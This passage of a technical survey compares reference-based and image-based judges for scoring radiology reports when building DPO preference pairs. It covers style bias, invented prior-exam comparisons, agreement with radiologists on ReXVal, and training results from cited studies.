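BERTScore, the other judge in CheXalign, also depends heavily on style. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then changed a few lines of the rewrite to produce a draft with errors. Six of the seven metrics scored the drafts significantly higher against the rewritten reports than against the originals, at every hospital. The difference was most consistent for BERTScore. The exception was a metric that had GPT-4 count the lines that needed correction. This test probably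 exaggerates the effect of style, because most lines in the drafts were identical to lines in the rewritten reports.

### What a preference pair may record

Both studies tested how judges score reports, but neither tested what models learn from those scores, so we can only infer the effect on preference pairs. If two drafts contain the same facts, the judge can still prefer the one written more like the reference, and DPO would then train the model on a difference in style.

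Suppose an X-ray shows a small effusion and a nodule, and both drafts report the effusion but miss the nodule. Draft 1 also lists three normal findings, while draft 2 says that everything else is normal. The table gives their GREEN scores, assuming that the judge counts the missed nodule as the only significant error and, as in the granuloma case, doesn't match a list of normal findings with a summary of them.

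| | Reference lists the normal findings | Reference sums them up |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 (lists them) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Draft 2 (sums them up) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

Which draft is chosen depends entirely on the radiologist's writing habits. Dropping pairs with small score gaps would not reliably remove such cases, because style alone produces a gap of 0.30 in the first column.

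In CheXalign, one model writes all four drafts, which limits how much they differ in style. The chosen drafts also agreed better with the references on the 14 CheXbert labels, so facts influenced many of the pairs. Style probably matters most for normal X-rays, where several drafts may be correct and differ only in wording. Some of these style preferences will cancel out if the references come from radiologists with different habits, but if they come from one hospital with a house style, most will favor that style.

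Jeong and colleagues note that following local writing conventions may be part of what makes a report good. But a developer could mistake the higher scores that come from learning those conventions for better reading of X-rays, and the gain might disappear at a hospital where radiologists write differently.

### Comparisons with an X-ray the model never saw

Rewarding style can also lead to false claims, because GREEN can reward a model for guessing how an X-ray compares with an earlier one that the model never received. Whether guessing raises the score depends on how often radiologists make that comparison.

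Suppose two drafts differ only in that one describes an effusion as "larger than before". The draft without this comparison has an extra error if the reference includes it, and the draft with it has an extra error if the reference makes no comparison. If both errors count as significant, guessing that the effusion has grown leads to fewer significant errors on average whenever more than half of the references for similar X-rays include that comparison.

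More than 76% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR's training data refer to earlier exams, according to research cited in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Any particular comparison is less common, so guessing one won't always be rewarded. But the image may help a model guess. A breathing tube suggests a patient in intensive care who has frequent X-rays, and a model could learn that a guessed comparison is likely to be rewarded for such patients.

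Wrongly guessing "stable" may delay treatment, and wrongly guessing "worsening" may lead to unnecessary procedures. Even a correct guess can leave out information, because "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell a doctor whether the heart is enlarged.

### Training models not to invent comparisons

DPO can also work against this habit with the right pairs. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the radiologist's report as the rejected answer. For the chosen answer, GPT-4 edited the same report to remove references to earlier exams. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleted a line that said only "No change from prior image". This gave 19,806 pairs without a judge to rank drafts.

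Most lines were the same in both reports, so they also tried a version of DPO that gives those lines less weight. It replaces the log-probability of a report with

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

where $y_i$ is a line of the report, and $w_i$ is 1 for a line that mentioned an earlier exam or that GPT-4 rewrote, and $\gamma$ for any other line. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the edited lines count.

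The table shows results on 1,383 test studies. Lower RadCliQ scores are better. The "cleaned" references are the radiologists' reports after GPT-4 removed comparisons.

| Model | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | RadCliQ, original references | RadCliQ, cleaned references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.34 | 1.391 | 1.378 |
| After imitating cleaned reports | 1.28 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 1.335 | 1.285 |
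| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 1.419 | 1.362 |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 1.360 | 1.316 |

DPO reduced the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Imitating the cleaned reports barely reduced them, though it gave the best accuracy scores. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons from the training reports, which may partly explain why imitation barely reduced the invented ones.

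The model with the fewest invented comparisons ($\gamma = 0.5$) scores worse than the starting model against the original references and better against the cleaned ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but we would expect this reversal if scoring against the original references rewards invented comparisons. This model may also be less accurate. In a blinded check of 33 studies, a radiologist or radiology resident found clinically significant errors in 85% of its reports, compared with 64% for the starting model and for ordinary DPO.

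Later work tried to keep the ability to make comparisons when they are justified. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained MedGemma with the patient's earlier studies, when available, and other clinical information, using supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs. When tested without any of this context, the model used words such as "new" or "unchanged" in 10.7% of findings sections and 25.8% of impressions, compared with 22.9% and 43.8% for a model trained only on single images. A model that has seen comparisons together with the evidence for them seems less likely to make them up.

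Li and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations rather than its weights. They compared activations on reports with and without remarks such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged", looked for a direction these remarks shared, and pushed the activations away from it while the model wrote. With BiomedGPT, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a report contained such remarks fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and agreement with the references on 14 labels rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The method seemed less suited to LLaVA-Med, which handles image information differently.

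The advantage of this approach is that a developer can switch it off when an earlier X-ray is available. Li and colleagues object that a model trained on reports without comparisons loses the ability to make valid ones. The same objection seems to apply to DPO when the rejected report in each pair is always the one that makes comparisons.

For developers who build pairs with a reference-based judge, these results suggest either removing comparisons with earlier X-rays from the references before judging or giving the model those X-rays. Otherwise, the judge may keep rewarding the guesses that these methods try to suppress.

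### Several references, or one standard style

One way to make a judge less sensitive to style is to give it several versions of the reference and keep the highest score:

$$s(y) = \max_i \, s(y, r_i)$$

Here $y$ is the draft and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the versions. The draft gets its score from whichever version is closest to its style. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to reword each reference in ten ways, such as changing its sentence structure or formality. Its tests included pairs of image captions from which people had picked the better one. When both captions were correct and written by people, or when both came from models, the extra references made every metric agree with people more often.

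On Chinese-to-English translations, keeping the highest score among the reference versions raised the correlation with human ratings by an average of 2.9 points across six metrics, while taking the mean lowered it by 1.1. A mean still penalises a good answer for being unlike most of the versions.

This evidence comes from everyday text, and Tang and colleagues warn that rewording technical terms could cause errors in fields such as biomedicine. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, the radiologists' check of the rewritten reports suggests that careful rewording can work for X-rays. They recommend testing models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary.

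Using the highest score doesn't remove every effect of style. In the earlier example, draft 1 would get 0.80 and draft 2 would get 0.67, because GREEN gives credit for each normal finding. A judge that ignored normal findings would count one match and one omission in each draft. Rewording also can't restore findings the radiologist left out.

Another option is to rewrite every reference in one style, close to that of the drafts. In the six-hospital study by Banerjee and colleagues, this improved agreement with two physicians' error counts in 31 of the 42 combinations of metric and hospital and reduced it in nine. The GPT-4-based metric's correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 using the original references and from 0.52 to 0.78 using the rewritten ones, although it fell at the Saudi hospital. BERTScore's correlation rose at three hospitals, fell at the other three, and never exceeded 0.17. These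 figures are rough because there were only 40 reports per hospital.

The example that sets the style also needs care. The one in GPT-4's prompt describes the heart as "stable compared with prior examinations", and a language model that copies this style might add its own comparisons with earlier examinations.

### Scoring extracted findings

A judge could also extract the findings from both texts and compare those instead of the wording. The tests by Jeong and colleagues give mixed support for this. CheXbert F1, which reduces each report to a fixed set of labels, rarely produced significant changes in ranking. RadGraph-F1 also extracts medical content, but it was the least steady of the five metrics in the table because the extracted terms must match exactly. Extraction seems to help only if different names for the same finding get the same label.

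*ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed scheme. A language model maps the findings in the reference to a fixed tree of medical terms and details such as location and severity. Templates turn these into multiple-choice questions, and another language model answers them using only the draft. Some questions concern broader terms, so a draft with "brain atrophy" gets partial credit when the reference has "diffuse brain atrophy". Others cover findings missing from the reference, to catch invented findings in the draft.

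On 100 pairs of chest X-ray reports, the resulting score correlated at 0.45 with radiologists' error counts, compared with 0.42 for GREEN. The difference and the sample are both small, and the correlation measures overall agreement rather than sensitivity to style. The method also takes more work, since it produces about 109 questions per MIMIC-CXR report. Judging four drafts for each of 80,000 X-rays, as in CheXalign, would require answering about 35 million questions.

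## Which judge agrees better with experts, and which trains the better model?

A reference-based judge makes mistakes when the reference report leaves something out or a draft differs from it in style, while a reference-free judge does so when it misreads the image or fails to use what it extracted from it. To find out which errors do more harm, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with those of radiologists, or train models on the verdicts and compare the models, but the two tests don't always favour the same judge.

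### How RadRef scores a report without a reference

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, November 2026) scores a report by comparing it with a vision-language model's assessment of the X-ray on each of 69 findings.

MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model, answers two opposite questions about each finding: is it present, and is the chest free of it? If the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$ for the first question and $a$ for the second, its belief that the finding is present is

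$$I = \frac{p + (1 - a)}{2}$$

A model that tends to answer yes might give 0.9 and 0.8, which makes its belief 0.55, close to complete uncertainty. Another model writes five free-text descriptions of the X-ray, and the belief in a finding is set to at least the share that mention it. If four of the five mention an effusion, the belief is at least 0.8.

GPT-4o-mini, which is shown only the draft, then labels each finding as present, absent or not mentioned in the draft. A finding mentioned with hedging counts as present, and "lungs are clear" marks every finding it rules out as absent. A draft should therefore get the same credit for summarizing normal findings as for listing them, unlike with GREEN.

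The scoring rule comes from the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. It treats reporting a finding as a forecast of $q = 1$, denying it as $q = 0$ and silence as $q = 1/2$. The score compares each forecast with silence, whose penalty is always 1/4:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{4} - \big[\,I(1-q)^2 + (1-I)\,q^2\,\big]$$

This works out to $I - 0.75$ for reporting a finding and $0.25 - I$ for denying it.

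| Belief that the finding is present | Draft reports it | Draft denies it | Draft doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.15 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.65 | +0.15 | 0 |

Reporting a finding raises the score only when the belief that it is present is above 0.75, and denying it raises the score only when that belief is below 0.25. In between, leaving the finding out scores best. The full score is a weighted sum over the findings, divided by the maximum possible for that X-ray before a final adjustment for uncertainty. Findings get more weight if they matter for the doctor's question or if the image model is confident about them.

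A draft misses out on 0.15 if it omits a finding with a belief of 0.9, and loses 0.65 if it invents one with a belief of 0.1. Suppose the X-ray shows an enlarged heart and effusions, and all weights are equal. A draft that reports both but invents a broken rib scores 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.65 = −0.35 before scaling. A draft that says only "The heart is enlarged." scores 0.15 and wins, as it did with the claim-checking judge for photographs. However, a draft that correctly reports both findings scores 0.30 and beats the one-sentence draft, so RadRef does reward completeness.

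In one case from the paper, the image model's confidence was 0.80 for an effusion and 0.36 for a widened mediastinum. The radiologist's report mentioned the effusion, but a draft by MAIRA-2, a report-writing model, left it out and reported the widening instead. The radiologist's report scored 0.20 and the draft scored 0.04. A radiologist who checked the draft also marked the effusion as missing.

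RadRef ignores the side and severity of a finding and any change since an earlier X-ray. It therefore can't reward a guess about such a change, but it gives full credit for reporting an effusion on the wrong side.

### Agreement with radiologists on ReXVal

The usual test for such metrics is the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023), which has 50 studies from MIMIC-CXR, each with its radiologist's report and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. A metric agrees with them on a pair of candidates if it gives the higher score to the one with fewer errors.

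Schwartz and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same X-ray, as a judge does when building preference pairs. They counted false findings and omissions, the two types of error that RadRef can detect. The table leaves out pairs that the metric scored equally. RadFact uses a language model to check whether the statements in one report follow from the other, and ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure overlap in wording.

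| Metric | Both error types | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| GREEN | 73.9% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| RadRef | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| RadFact | 72.6% | 76.9% | 55.8% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 65.3% | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 59.3% | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| BERTScore | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 50.2% | 46.1% | 51.9% |
| BLEU-4 | 45.1% | 42.2% | 49.1% |

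RadRef's agreement with experts is 73.1%, within a point of GREEN's, and it doesn't read the radiologist's report. But that figure leaves out ties, and RadRef gave the two sides different scores in only 61.8% of pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its agreement drops to 64.3%, 8.3 points below CRIMSON. Even that difference could be chance, because the set has only 50 X-rays and the 95% confidence interval for RadRef's 73.1% runs from 60.9% to 84.4%. Ties also do less harm than wrong verdicts when building preference pairs, because a developer can drop the tied pairs and lose only some data.

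The result depends heavily on the image model. Agreement was 68.6% with Lingshu-32B in place of MedGemma-27B, but only 43.3% with the small MedGemma-4B, which is worse than guessing. The verdicts also depend on the image. When Schwartz and colleagues scored reports against other patients' X-rays, agreement fell by about four standard deviations.

*CRIMSON*, which ranks first in the table, compares the draft with a reference and weights each abnormal finding by urgency. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for a non-urgent one that would change treatment, 0.25 for a minor one, and 0 for a harmless one expected at the patient's age. If no details are wrong, the score is the weight of the matched findings minus that of the invented ones, divided by the total weight in the reference. Suppose the reference contains an urgent pneumothorax (weight 1) and a moderate effusion (weight 0.5). A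 draft that reports only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, and one that reports only the effusion scores 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. GREEN would give both drafts 0.5.

Published figures for these metrics often look different because they compare reports on different X-rays. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, who built CRIMSON, report these figures as Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the range across ReXVal's four sets of candidates.

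| Metric | Correlation with significant errors, across X-rays |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 |
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54–0.67 |
| BERTScore | 0.46–0.58 |
| RadGraph | 0.41–0.64 |
| RaTEScore | 0.39–0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.12–0.35 |

ROUGE-L does nearly as well as GREEN here, yet it is no better than chance at ranking two reports on the same X-ray. Schwartz and colleagues point to a likely reason. Across X-rays, the number of errors correlates at 0.546 with report length alone, so a metric can do well by detecting which cases are complicated, but this doesn't help it choose between drafts on one X-ray.

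### ReXVal's radiologists graded against the written report

ReXVal gives reference-based judges an advantage because its radiologists counted errors in each candidate report by comparing it with the original radiologist's report. If a candidate mentioned an enlarged heart that was visible in the image but missing from the original report, the mention counted as a false finding. A judge that looked at the image and correctly credited the finding would therefore agree less with the radiologists. GREEN has a further advantage because it uses the same six error types as the ReXVal radiologists.

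RadPref, the 100-case set released with CRIMSON, has the same limitation. Its three radiologists rated each candidate on overall quality and correctness relative to the reference report.

Schwartz and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which two radiologists graded reports against the X-ray for 100 MIMIC-CXR studies that are not in ReXVal. For each study, they read the original radiologist's report and a draft by MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad, unlabeled and in random order. They marked visible findings that a report left out and claims that the image didn't support.

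The table shows how often each metric ranked two of the 100 machine-written drafts in the same order as each reader, counting ties as half right. These drafts describe different X-rays, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the ReXVal percentages.

| | False findings: reader 1 / reader 2 | Omissions: reader 1 / reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 75.8% / 76.0% | 63.1% / 49.2% |
| RadRef | 50.1% / 51.9% | 64.1% / 53.0% |
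| GREEN | 51.6% / 58.7% | 61.0% / 53.4% |
| RadRef-FF | 53.4% / 61.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 59.0% / 67.7% | 56.5% / 50.2% |
| The other reader | 71.0% / 57.5% | 65.6% / 62.7% |

RadRef-FF is a version that only counts findings the draft reports although the image model's belief is below 0.25.

The image judge did not come out ahead when reports were graded against the image. No metric differed significantly from RadRef on omissions, and CRIMSON, which reads only text, was far better on false findings. CRIMSON agreed with each reader more often than the readers agreed with each other. A radiologist's report evidently contains much of the information needed to catch invented findings, even if it has gaps. That report was also one of the two the readers graded, so it may have drawn their attention to the findings it mentions.

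The readers were not very consistent. The reliability of one reader's error count was 0.21, where 1 is perfect, so even an excellent judge would show modest agreement with them.

RadRef can also compare the radiologist's own report with the draft. A judge that uses that report as its reference can't do this. RadRef ranked the two in the same order as the readers did on 63.0% of the studies. For omissions, its Kendall correlation with the readers was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the readers themselves.

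On a larger set of 500 studies, however, RadRef gave 23.4% of the radiologists' reports a negative score, meaning they scored worse than an empty report. Some of these reports may contain real mistakes, but no radiologist checked them. The share of negative scores differed by 15.4 percentage points between the two main image models, so many of the low scores probably come from the models misreading images.

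### Beyond chest X-rays

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, first published in April 2026) tested whether language-model judges also work for other scans. All the judges were text-only and used a reference. In one test set, RadEval, experts counted the errors in three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays. The other, RaTE-Eval, has 444 test pairs from a collection that covers nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body. Experts gave each candidate in it an overall score from 0 to 5.

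They ran the GREEN and CRIMSON prompts on three general-purpose models. They also tested their own prompt, VERT, which asks for the same error counts as GREEN but has the model choose an overall score instead of calculating it with a formula. The table shows Kendall correlations with the experts.

| Model | Test set | CRIMSON | GREEN | VERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | RadEval | 0.264 | 0.332 | 0.371 |
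| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RadEval | 0.263 | 0.319 | 0.338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RadEval | 0.201 | 0.293 | 0.329 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | RaTE-Eval | 0.218 | 0.420 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RaTE-Eval | 0.269 | 0.344 | 0.427 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RaTE-Eval | 0.295 | 0.432 | 0.453 |

GREEN beat CRIMSON every time, even on chest X-rays, for which CRIMSON was designed. CRIMSON's lead on ReXVal may therefore be due as much to ReXVal as to CRIMSON. Agreement also depends on how the experts give their opinion. With GPT-4.1 mini, GREEN's plain error count correlated with the experts' judgments at 0.561 on RadEval, where they counted errors, but at only 0.197 on RaTE-Eval, where they gave an overall score.

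More reasoning didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, whose correlation on RaTE-Eval with GREEN's prompt fell from 0.449 at the low reasoning setting to 0.200 at the high one. Training Qwen3-30B on about 1,500 expert-scored examples raised its correlation on RaTE-Eval to 0.578, but the trained model reached only 0.185 on RadEval. A judge trained on one hospital's ratings may therefore not work elsewhere.

Bologna and colleagues also introduced one to three errors into reference reports and checked whether the judges could count them. With GREEN's prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's count correlated at 0.91 with the number of invented findings but at 0.75 with the number of deleted ones. All the judges undercounted when more than one finding was missing. So even with a complete reference, a judge can miss some of what a draft leaves out, and it may score a draft with three omissions about the same as a draft with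 one.

### Does a reference help the judge?

Agreement with experts is only an indirect measure of how useful a judge's preference pairs are. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (February 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Shi, Liu and colleagues trained the same models on verdicts the same judges gave with and without references. The study covers only text, mostly the kind of general instructions people give chatbots.

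The first test used 11 open models as judges on five collections of answer pairs with human verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the references. Average accuracy was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one. The references also raised the judges' average agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4%.

References helped weak judges most. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 73.2% for Mistral-Nemo and from 71.8% to 79.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It hardly changed for Llama-3.1-70B (85.6% to 85.9%) and fell slightly for Qwen-2.5-14B (83.3% to 82.4%). A strong judge can probably produce most of the information in GPT-4o's answer without seeing it. With human-edited references, even the strongest judges improved on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

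*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern on maths, logic and other reasoning questions. The references were correct answers from existing question collections, and the judge had to decide whether a single answer was right.

| Judge | Without the correct answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% |
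| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |

The smallest judge gained nothing, presumably because it couldn't compare answers reliably. Qwen3-32B gained 17 points, since it could compare answers well but often couldn't solve the problem.

Both results fit the explanation that a reference helps to the extent that it contains information the judge lacks and can use. By this reasoning, a radiologist's report should greatly help a text-only judge of X-ray reports, which has no other information about the patient. It should help less when the judge can also see the X-ray, and the benefit should shrink as image judges get better at reading X-rays.

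### Does it train a better model?

For the training experiment, Shi, Liu and colleagues used 60,000 instructions and references from DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $40 in total. They first trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the references. Each model then wrote five answers per instruction and judged its own answers by comparing all ten possible pairs. The best and worst answers to each instruction became a preference pair for DPO.

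The table shows results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a stronger model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The rows below "after imitating the references" differ only in what ranked the answers. ArmoRM is a separate reward model that was trained on preference data and needs no reference.

| | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
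|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| + DPO, ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| + DPO, BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| + DPO, own verdicts without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| + DPO, own verdicts with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| + DPO, ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

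Giving the judge a reference improved the trained model in all four columns, by 2.3 to 5.6 points. Both versions had already been trained to imitate the same references, so this gain comes from using them again for judging. Most of the improvement from DPO came without a reference, though. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 13.6 points when it judged without a reference and another 5.6 when it judged with one.

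ArmoRM did about as well as the judge with references for Llama and slightly worse for Qwen. A reference can make up for a weak judge, but a developer who has a strong reference-free judge may not need one. The two formulas that only compare wording with the reference did worst, so having a reference matters less than how the judge uses it.

The references don't have to be excellent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, judging with a reference still beat judging without one for Llama, by 44.4 to 42.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 to 41.7 on Arena-Hard. The benefit was substantial for coding and maths with both models, but smaller for creative tasks with Qwen. X-ray reports are closer to coding and maths than to creative tasks.

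Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that more accurate judges train better models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems by reinforcement learning, using several judges to check its answers against the correct ones. Judges that were more accurate on the paper's benchmark produced larger gains, and weak judges sometimes made the model worse.

It is uncertain how far this applies to images. Shi, Liu and colleagues took all the references in their training experiment from language models, which had the same information as the judge. A radiologist's report adds information from the image, but it also has omissions and habits of style that a chatbot's answer may lack. CheXalign trained models only on reference-based verdicts, while RLAIF-V and LLaVA-Critic worked with photographs and used judges that were given the image. Their models, images and tests all differ, so comparing their results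 can't show which kind of judge is better. A fair test would have both judges rank the same drafts, train the same starting model on each set of pairs, and ask radiologists to grade the results against the X-rays.

### Why did BERTScore's pairs work in CheXalign?

BERTScore agreed with radiologists on only 57.5% of ReXVal pairs, and in the chatbot experiment it produced worse preference pairs than a judge with no reference. In CheXalign, however, preference pairs built with BERTScore improved the weaker model about as much as those built with GREEN. Several explanations are possible, but no one has tested any of them directly.

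ReXVal may be unfair to BERTScore. For each X-ray, Yu, Endo and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR training reports for the one that scored highest on each of four metrics, including BERTScore, and used these four reports as the candidates. The candidate chosen for its BERTScore should therefore always have the highest BERTScore of the four, however many errors it contains. That candidate appears in three of the six pairs for each X-ray, so the selection method determines half of BERTScore's preferences in advance. Searching so many reports is also likely to find some whose scores overstate their quality. None of the candidates were chosen for their GREEN, CRIMSON or RadRef scores. In CheXalign, the drafts were random samples from the model.

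Choosing the best and worst of four drafts also makes the judge's task easier. If the drafts' true quality and their scores both follow bell curves, and the judge ranks 57.5% of random pairs correctly, the draft it scores highest would be better than the one it scores lowest about 64% of the time. For a judge that ranks 73.9% of random pairs correctly, the figure is about 88%. With tens of thousands of pairs, even 64% could be enough for training if the errors were random. However, the easier task can't explain why BERTScore did as well as GREEN, because it helps GREEN even more.

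Another possibility is that X-ray reports are so stereotyped that similar wording usually means similar findings. This should be especially true when one model writes all the drafts. If two drafts are identical except that one mentions an effusion, any difference in their BERTScores comes from that mention. ReXVal's candidates are real reports on other patients and vary more in style, and chatbot answers vary even more. The reader test offers some support for this explanation, because on machine-written drafts BERTScore matched both readers better than GREEN did on false findings, though worse on omissions.

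The final tests in CheXalign may also have overstated the benefit of using BERTScore, because scoring against radiologists' references favours a model that has learned their habits, including their usual omissions. In the chatbot experiment, the final tests did not use the references from training, and the pairs chosen with BERTScore helped much less. If this bias is the main reason for the difference, radiologists who graded CheXalign's reports against the X-rays would see a smaller improvement than the final tests did.

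A judge's weaknesses also matter only if the drafts expose them. Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's reports with a text that contains no findings. BERTScore rated the text without findings above the report 90.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for CRIMSON, 30.7% for RadRef and 10.7% for GREEN. This flaw would do serious harm if a model could write such a text and be rewarded for it, but it does no harm when all four drafts are ordinary reports.

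### A break-even example for silent reports

None of these experiments shows which judge makes fewer mistakes when a report doesn't mention a finding, but omission counts from Kobayashi and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Among X-rays whose reports didn't mention the finding, they found an enlarged heart on 14 of 195 and an effusion on 16 of 81.

A reference-based judge treats the finding as absent on all these X-rays, so it is wrong exactly when the finding is present. We assume the image judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%.

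| | Enlarged heart (195 silent reports) | Effusion (81 silent reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 14 | 16 |
| Reference-based judge: findings missed | 14 | 16 |
| Image judge: findings missed | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Image judge: false alarms | 27.2 | 9.8 |
| Image judge: all errors | about 29 | about 12 |

The reference-based judge makes half as many errors as the image judge on enlarged hearts but more on effusions. Some reports don't mention a finding even though it is present. If the image judge is equally accurate on present and absent findings, it does better than the reference-based judge when its error rate is lower than the share of such cases among all reports that don't mention the finding. It would need to be more than 80.2% accurate for effusions and more than 92.8% accurate for enlarged hearts.

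An accuracy of 85% is optimistic for current open models. Two radiologists achieved about that on Lotfinia and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and no model exceeded 73% on the same cases. In *RadRef*, when MedGemma-27B was confident, it missed findings at a rate of 17.5% and invented them at a rate of 12.5%, which is close to the assumed accuracy. But it was confident about only 55% of findings, and the correct answers for this check came from radiologists' reports. It ranked a present finding above an absent one 82.4% of the time. If its beliefs follow bell curves, that corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 75% when it has to decide every case. The image judge would then make about 49 errors on enlarged hearts and 20 on effusions, more than the other judge on both findings.

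Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. The reference-based judge's errors are all missed findings, while most of the image judge's are false alarms. At 85% accuracy, the image judge is the better choice even for enlarged hearts if missing one does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The errors may also differ in their effect on training. If the image judge's mistakes were random, they would only weaken the training signal, whereas omissions always push the model to say less, so the judge with more errors could train the better model. But a vision-language model probably misreads similar X-rays in similar ways, and the model in training can learn those mistakes too.

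The example covers only effusions that the reports don't mention. In the same data, another 126 X-rays showed an effusion that the report did mention. A reference-based judge that reads the report correctly makes no errors on these, while an image judge with 85% sensitivity misses about 19. Over both groups, the reference-based judge makes 16 errors and the image judge about 31. The image judge therefore reduces errors on effusions only if the developer limits it to X-rays whose reports don't mention one.

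## Can a judge use both the image and a reference, or write its own reference?

A judge can use both the image and the radiologist's report, checking the image more closely where a draft and the report disagree. If no expert has described the image, a model can write a substitute reference first. Developers have tried all of these approaches, though much of the evidence again comes from everyday photographs.

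### Giving an image judge a true description

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, began with a reward model that took the image as input. They trained it on 10,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the answer with less made-up content. The reward model sometimes failed to detect made-up content, so they added text to its input. For most photographs the text was five existing captions, and for some questions it was a written explanation of the correct answer. The reward model received this text both during training and when scoring new answers.

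The table shows how reinforcement learning with each reward model affected a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. LLaVA-Bench has open-ended questions, MMHal-Bench penalises made-up content, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test.

| Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Sees the image | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Sees the image and the added text | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

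Without the added text, the model learned to write longer answers that were no more accurate. Made-up content decreased when the text was added, but Sun and colleagues introduced penalties for length and for wrong multiple-choice answers at the same time, so the text may explain only part of the decrease. MMHal-Bench also has only 96 questions.

Five captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, but the crowdworkers could see the image. The reward model, unlike GREEN's scoring rule, could therefore learn from their choices that a detail can be true even if no caption mentions it.

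In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of text help a judge that already sees the image. They used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 difficult prompts about images, each with an expert's reference answer. The judge compared two models' answers, and the table shows how well its ratings correlated with people's.

| Extra text for the judge | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
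|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Caption of the image | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Expert's reference | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Caption, reference and a guideline favouring correct, concise answers | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The reference helped far more than the caption, probably because the reference answers the question, while a caption may omit the relevant detail. But the people who rated the answers also had the references, which makes a judge with the same text look better than it would if compared with independent raters.

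A reference doesn't help every judge. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges compared the outputs of computer-vision programs, and the reference was another image. Adding the reference lowered accuracy by 8.8 percentage points for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, but raised it by 4.9 to 9.8 points for five stronger models.

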